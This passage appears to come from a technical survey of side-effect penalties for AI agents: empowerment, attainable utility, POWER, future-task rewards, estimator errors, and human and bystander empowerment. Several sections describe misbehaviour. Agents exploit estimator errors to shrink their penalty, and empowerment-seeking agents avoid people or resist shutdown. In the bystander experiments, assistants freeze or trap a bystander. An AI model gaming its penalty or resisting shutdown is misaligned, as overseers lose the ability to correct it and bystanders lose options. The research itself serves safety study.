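Losing the bedroom and keeping the kitchen would produce an average change of 0.56, so the attainable utility penalty is larger for the exchange than for the loss of one option. Penalties based on empowerment or on the average best return would be zero for the exchange.

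A few random rewards are enough to detect such an exchange. About 7% of random rewards would change by less than 0.1, so a single one could miss it. With five independent rewards, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in half a million.

It is less obvious that the robot *should* avoid the exchange. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes side-effect avoidance as a game in which a human tells the AI its objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI should maximise its expected performance over the plausible objectives. If all four rooms are equally likely to matter, going through the door does not lower its expected performance, so any reason to penalise the move must come from outside the game. One argument is that the status quo already reflects what people want, so the kitchen and the bedroom are probably worth more than two rooms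 picked at random. A designer who doesn't know which rooms matter can penalise every change as a precaution.

### Action encoding and the horizon

*Conservative Agency* is partly right to object that empowerment is too sensitive to the action encoding. Engineers can change an encoding by adding a redundant command or by splitting a command into smaller ones, and these two changes have different effects.

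Adding a redundant command doesn't change an agent's empowerment. An agent with four moves that lead to four different cells has 2 bits of empowerment. If engineers add a second command for going north, the set of possible outcomes stays the same, so the channel capacity does too.

Splitting a command does matter if the horizon is a fixed number of steps, as in the example of the walk to the door. If every move on an open grid needed a second command to confirm it, five-step empowerment would fall from 5.93 to 3.70 bits. Fixing the horizon in seconds and doubling the number of steps corrects for this. With a random stopping time, $\gamma$ has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.995 instead.

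Attainable utility is also sensitive to step size. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the blog post that introduced the measure, Turner shows that dividing actions into finer steps can raise the total penalty but never lower it. Suppose a robot carries a crate across a corridor. Halfway across, the crate blocks the way and lowers one auxiliary value by 3, and the value recovers when the crate reaches the far side. If crossing is a single action, the penalty is 0. If it takes two actions, the penalty is 3 for each, or 6 in total. Turner leaves open whether a good penalty should depend on step size. Any error from finer steps makes the penalty too cautious, whereas finer steps at a fixed horizon can put a vase beyond the range of an empowerment calculation.

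Turner also objects, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and does not account for the agent's discount rate. This is true of the original definition, but Ji and colleagues' random stopping time uses the discount factor. Attainable utility also depends on that factor. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, low values of $\gamma$ produced large penalties for moving, because the auxiliary values depended too much on the agent's immediate surroundings. In the task where the agent could push a crate into a corner, a $\gamma$ of 0.996 worked best. Higher discount factors did worse because the auxiliary values took longer to learn.

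### POWER as an alternative

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proposes its own measure of an agent's control over the future, based on average optimal value:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted return the agent could obtain from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control, and turns the remaining total into an average per step. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there.

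Blocking doors in the building with two corridors reduced four routes to two without changing fixed-horizon empowerment, but it lowers POWER. If $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agent stays in the room it reaches, POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.617, because the agent can no longer choose the best corridor and the best room independently. Empowerment with a random stopping time is 0.5 bits before and after, since it still depends on where the agent is at only one moment. POWER has less of an advantage for far-sighted agents, because as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the one step in a corridor stops mattering and the two POWER values converge.

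Reversible moves have little effect on POWER when $\gamma$ is high. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Short-horizon empowerment can change far more when an agent drives into a corner.

The measures also treat large numbers of options differently. An agent that can move directly to any of $K$ states, and stay there, has a POWER of $K/(K+1)$ with uniform rewards. Going from two such states to one lowers POWER by 0.167, while going from 1,024 to 512 lowers it by only 0.001. Empowerment at a one-step horizon falls by one bit in both cases. When options only disappear, the attainable utility penalty with the same random rewards follows the same pattern as POWER. This is because attainable value doesn't rise for any reward function, so the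 average size of the changes equals the size of the change in the average. An agent with many options could therefore destroy half of them with almost no attainable utility penalty.

This follows from giving every combination of objects its own unrelated reward. If each of ten switches contributed separately to the reward, breaking any one of them would reduce the attainable reward by the same amount. The reward distribution matters in other ways too. If all the reward is in the terminal state, being shut down gives the agent maximal POWER.

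Turner considers POWER the better measure, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* argues that optimal value suits Markov decision processes better than information does. POWER and potential empowerment share a weakness, because both take a maximum over policies, including those that no agent would find. An appendix to the paper notes that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, although it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win.

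### One random reward in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a large environment. Their agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and can move, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. The task reward depends on building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and green cells do not affect it. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

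The penalty was $\lambda$ times the change in attainable utility for a single auxiliary reward, which was the output of the learned encoder. It omitted the scaling term used in the gridworlds. The penalty began after 1.1 million steps, and $\lambda$ then rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent also used PPO but had no penalty. Turner and colleagues generally tested each task on four sets of eight random levels, with five training runs per set.

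| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Somewhat higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The last task is the most informative because cells appear at random. In the others, almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so a crude penalty for every difference from the starting state also protected the green cells. In two of those tasks it protected them better than attainable utility did, though the agent earned less reward. In the last task, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

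The results still depended on the choice of reward. Turner and colleagues also tried a random projection, which turns the observation into one number using a fixed random formula instead of a trained encoder. It removed 48% of the side effects in the task with random cells but made little difference in the others. On the easier building task, just over half of the side effects remained in a separate series of runs with the standard settings, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The main tests used the same levels as training. When each episode used a new level, side effects tended to increase, although the penalised agents still caused fewer than the unpenalised one.

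These results lend some support to the idea behind empowerment. The 2018 post speculated that the content of the auxiliary rewards may hardly matter, because they all depend on power. It even suggested using a single reward that equals 1 while the agent is switched on. If that is right, one number per state could capture most side effects, and empowerment is a candidate for that number. A random reward has the advantage that its value depends on which states the agent can still reach, so that value will usually change after an exchange like the one at the sliding door.

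Attainable utility may also take less training to learn. The encoder and value function took 1.1 million steps, whereas the skill-based estimator SEE trained for 100 to 500 million steps in its robot tests. The environments are too different for a direct comparison, but learning one value function is simpler than learning a set of distinguishable skills.

### Rewarding future tasks

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. The simplest version adds a bonus to the task reward:

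$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state $i$, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the reachability of that state from $s$, discounted by $\gamma$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task ends at each step.

On its own, this bonus encourages interference. An agent that takes the customer's sushi keeps more future tasks possible, and in the gridworld test it did so in every episode. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. Both agents then try to reach the goal, and the real agent gets credit only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, the value of each future task becomes

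$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the real agent needs 10 steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs 20, the credit is $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82. Being closer than the reference agent earns nothing extra. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline world, no task involving that dish can earn any credit, so the agent has no reason to take it.

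The method takes the minimum inside the sum, so it compares the two agents task by task, as attainable utility compares rewards one by one. In the sliding door example, suppose each room is ten steps away. A robot that goes through the door gets no credit for the kitchen or bedroom, which it cannot reach, or for the garage or cellar, which the reference agent cannot reach. If the method added up each agent's tasks first and then took the smaller total, the robot would get full credit.

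Two small neural networks estimate these values, one for the starting state and one for the goal. Each compresses its input into five numbers, and their combined output predicts the value of reaching that goal from that state. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent earn at least 90% of the task reward. With these learned values, the reference agent reduced interference in the sushi test from an average of 0.64 instances per episode to 0.05. Their proof that the filter removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic worlds.

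The method requires choosing $F$ instead of defining side effects. Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover more complicated ones, since an agent that leaves two vases whole can still do a task that needs both. They suggest learning $F$ from human feedback, as with the weights in relative reachability.

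## How estimation errors distort a penalty

In a large environment, a penalty on lost empowerment compares two estimates, one for the baseline state and one for the state the agent has brought about. The two often differ by only about one bit, so a small error can change the size of the penalty, or even its sign.

### Subtracting two lower bounds

Suppose an agent has 3.0 bits of empowerment in the baseline state and 2.5 bits after damaging something. An estimator gives lower bounds of 2.2 bits for the baseline and 2.4 bits after the damage. Both bounds are valid, since neither exceeds the true value. But the agent seems to have gained 0.2 bits when it has lost 0.5, so a penalty for lost empowerment would be zero.

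Let $g(s)$ be the shortfall, the amount by which the estimate for state $s$ falls below the true value. With $s'$ as the baseline,

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s') - \hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \big[\mathcal{E}(s') - \mathcal{E}(s)\big] - \big[g(s') - g(s)\big]$$

In the example, the shortfalls are 0.8 and 0.1, so the estimated loss is $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$. Equal shortfalls would cancel, whatever their size. But a lower bound guarantees only that each shortfall is at least zero, so either one could be larger.

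Belikov's two inequalities show that the shortfall comes partly from the decoder and partly from the agent's choice of actions or skills. Both parts are likely to be similar before and after the agent steps across an empty floor. They are less likely to be similar before and after an object breaks, because the agent may have practiced much more in one situation than in the other.

Random errors also raise the loss penalty on average, because it counts only decreases. If each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, a harmless step produces an average penalty of $0.2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.11 bits. Over 100 harmless steps this adds up to 11 bits, as much as the penalty for breaking 11 vases. One network's errors in neighbouring states are often similar, which would reduce the total.

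### Limits on measuring information

Better training cannot remove all of these errors. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit for any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N \geq 50$ samples. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, it will almost always be at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats.

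A small sample contains little information about rare outcomes. If an agent draws 1,000 outcomes from 50 million equally likely states, there is a 99% chance that no state comes up twice. The sample then looks like one drawn from a trillion states. A method that has to be right in both cases cannot guarantee much more than $\log_2$ of 50 million, about 26 bits.

The limit hardly matters in a small room, where an agent has only a few bits of empowerment. But an agent that controls 100 independent switches has 100 bits, and an estimator would need more than 90 trillion samples from a single starting state to guarantee a value that high.

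The ceiling on contrastive estimates is much lower. With 512 candidates it is $\log_2 512$, or 9 bits. When empowerment falls from 12 bits to 10, the estimate falls only from 8.88 to 8.55, even if every option is perfectly reliable and the classifier makes no avoidable mistakes. The 10-bit ceiling in Ji and colleagues' method, SEE, would cause the same problem in the ten-square room with ten vases. The robot starts with 13.3 bits there, so its empowerment would still be above the ceiling after it broke three vases.

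McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which they could calculate the true information. Each estimator received 128 samples at every training step, which gives the contrastive one a ceiling of 7 bits. Converted to bits, the results include these:

| True information | Contrastive estimate | Donsker-Varadhan estimate | Difference of entropies |
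|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 89.4 | 150.3 |

The Donsker-Varadhan estimate uses another lower bound, which has no fixed ceiling but is unstable. McAllester and Stratos's own method, the difference of entropies, fits one model to the outcomes alone and another to the outcomes given the input, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. The result can be too high or too low.

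McAllester and Stratos tuned each estimator using the correct answer, so these figures are favourable. Even so, the best estimate in the last row is wrong by 3 bits, which is an error of only 2% but as large as the loss from breaking three vases. They also tested the method on English sentences paired with unrelated German ones, which should share almost no information, and it gave −2.6 bits.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. Contrastive estimates vary little from batch to batch, but they are far too low when the true value is high. Other bounds are correct on average if the classifier is ideal, but vary a great deal. The paper introduces a family of bounds that lie between these extremes. None of the bounds tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the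 batch small.

*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that two common estimators with an ideal classifier have a variance of at least about $(e^I - 1)/n$ when the number of samples $n$ is large, where $I$ is the true information in nats. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 bits therefore takes over 200,000 samples when the true information is 10 bits, and over 200 million when it is 20 bits.

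### Why familiar states look richer

An estimate also depends on how much the agent has practised in a state. Suppose a robot has learned all eight of its options in the kitchen but only four of its 32 options in the workshop. If it moves from the kitchen to the workshop, its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5, but the estimate falls from 3 bits to 2, so the loss penalty applies to a harmless move.

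Once the robot is in the workshop, the error makes the penalty too small instead. Suppose the robot wrecks a machine and loses half of its 32 options, but can still do the four things it has learned. Its empowerment has fallen by one bit, but the estimate does not change. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from entering unfamiliar places and fails to protect what is in them.

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) studies this bias in skill learning, where it discourages agents from exploring. A decoder may fail to recognise a skill because several skills lead to the same state, or because it has seen too few examples from the state the skill reached. Only the first cause means the agent lacks control, but both lower the estimate.

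In an experiment in a gridworld of four rooms, an agent could learn at most 103 distinguishable skills, but ordinary agents never learned more than 30 and barely left the first room. Their estimated empowerment was therefore at most 4.9 bits, while the true value was about 6.7 bits. This shortfall is larger than the empowerment lost by breaking a vase.

Practice can also weaken a penalty during training. If an agent breaks the vase early in most episodes, it will practise mostly in the damaged room. Its estimate will then be more accurate for the damaged room than for the intact one, so it will underestimate the loss of options from breaking the vase. An agent that has rarely broken anything will overestimate the loss and be more careful.

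### Noise levels and units

Empowerment in a continuous world is infinite without noise, so the size of a loss of empowerment can depend on how much noise the calculation assumes. Real sensors and motors always have some noise, but Salge and colleagues point out that a simulation of a deterministic system has no natural noise level, so the designer has to choose one.

Daubt and Redder derive what happens when someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ to a single variable. For small $\epsilon$, and in bits,

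$$\mathcal{E}(s) \approx \max_{p(a)} h(S' \mid s) - \log_2\big(\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)$$

where $h$ is the continuous version of entropy. For an agent that can put an object anywhere along a line of length $L$, the first term is $\log_2 L$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the second term goes to minus infinity, so empowerment grows without limit.

The noise term cancels between two states only if the agent controls the same number of variables in both. Daubt and Redder could drop it from their reward because it was the same in every state. Suppose a robot can slide a vase along a 10-centimetre shelf. If it blocks half of the shelf, it loses one bit whether the noise is a millimetre or a micrometre. If it breaks the vase, it loses all control over the vase's position, which is worth about 4.6 bits with a millimetre of noise and 14.6 bits with a micrometre. The noise level therefore determines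 how much larger the penalty is for breaking the vase than for blocking the shelf.

Units matter for the same reason. In the Ant task, Ji and colleagues trained the classifier with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to all 42 variables, including positions and joint angles. Recording the positions in centimetres instead of metres, with the same noise setting, would shrink their noise from five centimetres to half a millimetre. Full control over one position would then count for 6.6 bits more. Leaving a variable out has the most extreme effect, because losing control over it then adds nothing to the penalty.

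### How an agent could exploit the estimate

No tests of an empowerment penalty have been published, so nobody knows how far an agent would exploit these errors. Training reinforces whatever actions lower the penalty, so an agent could exploit the errors without understanding the estimator.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated loss biases the estimate downward. Suppose an agent can do a job in ten ways, each of which destroys one bit of empowerment, and the errors in the estimated losses are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. If the agent picks the way with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average only 0.23 bits. The more alternatives the agent has, the more the estimate will understate the damage.

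The agent could also raise the estimate for its current state to offset real damage. For example, it could break a vase and then hold its gripper where a precise sensor can tell thousands of tiny movements apart. A classifier that fits such perturbations, like the flexible one in Ji and colleagues' tests, would make this easier. The designer could add more noise, but too much would also hide small objects that matter.

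An agent can also reduce the penalty by lowering the estimate for the baseline. If it chooses its own training data, it could do this by avoiding practice with anything it is likely to break.

### Possible remedies

An upper bound would help show whether a loss is real. Suppose the true values are again 3.0 and 2.5 bits, with lower bounds of 2.2 and 2.4 and upper bounds of 3.3 and 2.7. The change then lies between a gain of 0.5 bits ($2.7 - 2.2$) and a loss of 0.9 bits ($3.3 - 2.4$). A cautious designer could penalise the largest possible loss, but this proposal is untested and would also penalise many harmless actions.

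Upper bounds are also hard to obtain. Poole and colleagues explain that they are possible when the probability of each outcome given the input is known, which for an agent means having a model of the world. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, by Ji and colleagues, proves that any forecast of the agent's future state has a worst-case error at least as large as the agent's potential empowerment, so that error is an upper bound. If an agent can reach any of eight states and the forecast spreads its probability evenly over 16, the bound is 4 bits, one more than the true value. In a large world, someone would have to search for the policy for which the forecast is worst, and if the search missed it, the result might not be an upper bound.

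Using the same estimator for both states is easier, with the same noise, number of candidates and sampled skills. Both estimates should also come from the same moment in training. Ji and colleagues' version of Mohamed and Rezende's method produced very large values early in training, so comparing a new estimate with an old one could show a huge loss when nothing had changed. Sharing these settings should cancel some errors, but nobody appears to have measured how much this would improve a penalty.

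*ML-PWS* (2025) estimates mutual information as a difference between two entropies, as McAllester and Stratos do, but uses one learned model for both. The error in the first entropy then never exceeds the error in the second, so the difference is a valid lower bound. The errors for two states have no such fixed order, so using one network for both does not give a penalty the same guarantee.

One could also try to estimate the difference directly. In *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling*, Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund (2020) trained a classifier to estimate conditional mutual information directly, which an earlier method had calculated by subtracting one estimated bound from another. They reported better accuracy and lower variance. Nobody appears to have developed a similar method for the loss of empowerment between two states.

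Ensembles can reduce the bias towards familiar states. Strouse and colleagues trained several decoders and gave the agent a bonus for visiting states where they disagreed:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is decoder $i$'s probability distribution over skills. If one decoder gives skill A a probability of 100% and the other gives skill B a probability of 100%, the bonus is 1 bit. If neither decoder can distinguish the skills and both give each a probability of 50%, the bonus is zero because their distributions are identical.

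With this bonus, agents in the four-room world learned about three times as many skills, and the best runs reached about 90 skills, or 6.5 bits. The bonus also increased the number of skills across 57 Atari games. An ensemble without the bonus helped much less, so most of the improvement came from visiting new states. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that once some skills have reached a new area, the decoders come to agree about it, and the remaining skills get no bonus for going there.

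The experiments tested exploration. For a penalty, the agent could treat disagreement among the decoders as a warning that an estimate is unreliable, and ask a person before acting. This use is also untested, and it would miss any error that all the decoders share. If the agent has never used a tool, for example, the decoders may all agree on an estimate that leaves the tool out.

Researchers can check an estimator in small worlds where they know the exact empowerment. They should use data that the estimator has not trained on, because a classifier that has memorised its examples can give an estimate above the true value. An estimator that passes this check may still be inaccurate elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found that methods based on variational bounds worked in simple systems but failed in more complicated ones.

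Most existing checks compare the overall pattern of estimates with the true one, or look at where the highest values are. A penalty depends on differences between estimates, so those differences need to be tested. The ten-square room with ten vases would suit this test because its exact values are easy to calculate by counting. One could break each vase in turn and record how often the estimated loss has the right sign and how far it is from the true loss of one bit, then repeat this for moves that break nothing. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

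## Whose options are preserved

Empowerment usually measures what the agent itself can do, but designers who worry about side effects care mostly about what people can do. An agent can reduce a person's options without reducing its own. Suppose a robot and a person share the ten-square room, and the robot locks a door that divides it into two halves of five squares. The robot keeps the key, so it can still reach every square and its empowerment doesn't fall. The person can now reach only five squares, so their empowerment falls by one bit.

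### An agent with its own options to protect

An agent that tries to keep its own empowerment high has reason to survive and gather resources, as Ji and colleagues' agents did in Craftax, and to resist being switched off. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, treat this drive as useful. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves when this does not conflict with the other two duties. Salge and Polani propose a different kind of empowerment as a rough substitute for each law, with the robot's own empowerment replacing the law of self-protection.

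In one of their simulations, a robot shares a floor with a person, and a safety system turns the robot off when it comes too close to them. The robot has zero empowerment where it is turned off, so a robot seeking empowerment would stay away from the person. People also make the results of a robot's actions harder to predict. Suppose a robot sets a lamp and a person reverses the setting 10% of the time. The robot then has 0.53 bits of control over the lamp instead of 1, and it could recover the rest by keeping the person out of the room.

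Salge and Polani also describe a game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues in which the player could shoot arrows. A computer-controlled companion that sought empowerment avoided standing where the player could hit it, because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely. When the researchers changed the model to rule out the player killing the companion, it was less inclined to flee. But this changed only what the companion expected the player to do. An agent that learned that people intended to switch it off would still have the same reason to avoid them.

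### When the agent's options can stand in for ours

One possible reply, based on Turner and colleagues' case for attainable utility, is that an agent that can still pursue many goals can probably pursue the right one once its designers supply it. On this view the locked door does little harm, because a person who wants to cross the room can ask the robot to open the door.

The reply depends on the agent accepting the new goal. An agent that has disabled its off switch and ignores instructions may still have every option it started with, but people cannot use any of them. Penalising only lost options would not prevent this, as the off-switch gridworld showed.

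Using an agent's empowerment to protect people's options assumes that people lose options when the agent does. Shutdown is the clearest exception, since the robot loses all its options while the people around it may lose none. The two losses can also differ in size. If a robot can only leave a piano whole or break it, the piano adds one bit to the robot's empowerment, the same as a vase would, but a pianist would lose every piece they could have played on it if it broke.

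Some options are also worth less when only the agent has them. If the robot with the key breaks down or is busy elsewhere, nobody can get through the door. If two people want the room arranged differently, the robot's ability to arrange it either way doesn't determine whose wishes it will follow.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes a similar objection to both relative reachability and attainable utility. It argues that these measures show what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's perspective, when they should measure what people can do.

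### Measuring a person's empowerment

The simplest alternative keeps the formula for empowerment but applies it to the person's actions and what the person senses afterwards. A side-effect penalty could use the loss of the person's empowerment in place of the loss of the agent's own. Locking the door would then carry a penalty for the lost bit, and shutting the robot down would carry none unless people depended on it. The published experiments mostly do something else, which is to reward an agent for *raising* a person's empowerment. (In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement that AI "should maximize human empowerment", the word has its everyday sense of agency and freedom.)

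Salge and Polani use human empowerment as their substitute for the law against harming people. In a simulation, a laser stops a person from crossing a room, but the robot can block the beam without being damaged. A robot maximising the person's empowerment would stand in the beam, but only when the person is near it, because otherwise the far side is beyond the person's horizon. Standing right beside the person lowers their empowerment because the robot gets in the way.

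Salge and Polani replace obedience with transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot that maximises it stays where the person can influence it and responds predictably. This doesn't quite measure obedience, because a robot that reliably did the opposite of what it was told would score as high as one that obeyed. Salge and Polani do not present the three measures as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they intend the measures to be secondary to the robot's main task.

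### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to assistants that suggest code while someone types. A common complaint is that such assistants write too much. The programmer accepts a long suggestion and then has to repair the part that rested on a wrong guess. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer:

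1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely the next piece of the program is, given only the text before the cut.
3. Find the longest piece whose probability stays above a threshold, $2^{-\eta}$.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that piece and then stop.

The negative logarithm of a suggestion's probability is a one-sample estimate of the entropy of what the person would write. That entropy limits how much control writing the text could give them. With $\eta = 0.32$, the assistant learns to extend a suggestion for as long as the whole suggestion is at least 80% likely.

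The training programs were attempts by the language model Gemma-3-27B-it at 4,138 competitive programming problems. For testing, a language model also played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens (word fragments) of its own. The researchers compared Empower with untrained assistants and with assistants trained to write pieces of fixed or random length. These are the shares of 554 problems that the simulated programmer solved:

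| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first every time, although its lead in the fifth row was only about one standard error. The comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from Empower helping and how much from the other assistants hindering the programmer.

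Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One used Empower, and the other was the same model without training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. It made fewer suggestions (208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they accepted. The researchers set $\eta$ to 4 for this study, which lowers the threshold to about 6%, after people in a pilot liked that setting.

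The results support the view that an assistant can be more useful by leaving decisions to people. They are weaker evidence about side effects, because how predictable an action is doesn't measure its stakes. The researchers expect the method to extend to agents that take an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. But someone who nearly always types "yes" to confirm a deletion is very predictable, and an agent that typed it for them would remove their last chance to say no. The researchers also warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would produce a general power-seeking agent.

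### Helping one person at another's expense

Even an assistant that reliably empowers its user may take options away from other people. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, for example, leaves fewer for everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. They measure it by comparing the trained assistant $\pi_A$ with a reference assistant $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

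$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. The paper's theorem gives a sufficient condition for this, essentially by totaling the bystander's losses and gains. The bystander is worse off overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere.

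The experiments took place in grids of 5 by 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal, earned a point and received a new goal somewhere else, while the assistant moved boxes. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps and others to help the user reach their current goal. The reference assistant acted at random. There were 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities, and these are the shares in which the bystander lost empowerment:

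| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities did not always harm the bystander more. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to empower the user, so fewer of them happen to hurt the bystander. The effect of being able to freeze the bystander depended on the assistant's objective. Assistants serving the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do so, probably because empowerment was already calculated on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

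In the layouts with the largest losses, the bystander lost options in several other ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to build a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there.

This last case counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the bystander in the corner would be neutral. The random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, so the 27% might be higher if the reference were an assistant that never did. Since any decrease counts, the rates measure how often bystanders lost control but not how much they lost.

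The estimate is also cruder than the definition. The definition uses the trained assistant's behaviour, but the algorithm has everyone else act at random for three steps and measures how much the bystander's first move affects its final position. So it can detect that an assistant has walled the bystander in, but would miss an assistant that waits and then blocks whichever way the bystander turns.

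Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. The assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. With many bystanders, the assistant would have to know which actions each of them can take, and someone would have to decide how much each person's empowerment counts.

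### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham address the weighting problem, but they also replace the measure. They object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals, and that it assumes people never make mistakes. They introduced an alternative in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in 2026. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Let $C_h^g(s)$ be the probability that person $h$ will achieve goal $g$ from state $s$, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

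$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The sum includes every goal the person might have, so the agent doesn't have to guess which one they actually have. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding an unreachable goal should change nothing, and power over two unrelated situations should add up. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and they suggest setting it to 2.

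If a person can choose any of $k$ goals and achieve it immediately with certainty, their power is $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as their empowerment. The measures differ once chance is involved. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, one for a car or a boat and the other for a house or a farm. Their choice determines which pair the prize comes from, so they have 1 bit of empowerment. But they have at most a 50% chance of getting any particular prize. With each prize as a goal and $\zeta = 2$, their power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2)$, or 0 bits.

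Human error matters too. Suppose an agent can offer a menu of any length, and the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. Channel capacity grows with every added option, while goal-based power rises and then falls:

| Options on the menu | Empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 4.2 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1.5 bits |

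An agent maximising goal-based power would therefore offer about 19 options.

To combine several people's power into one number, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

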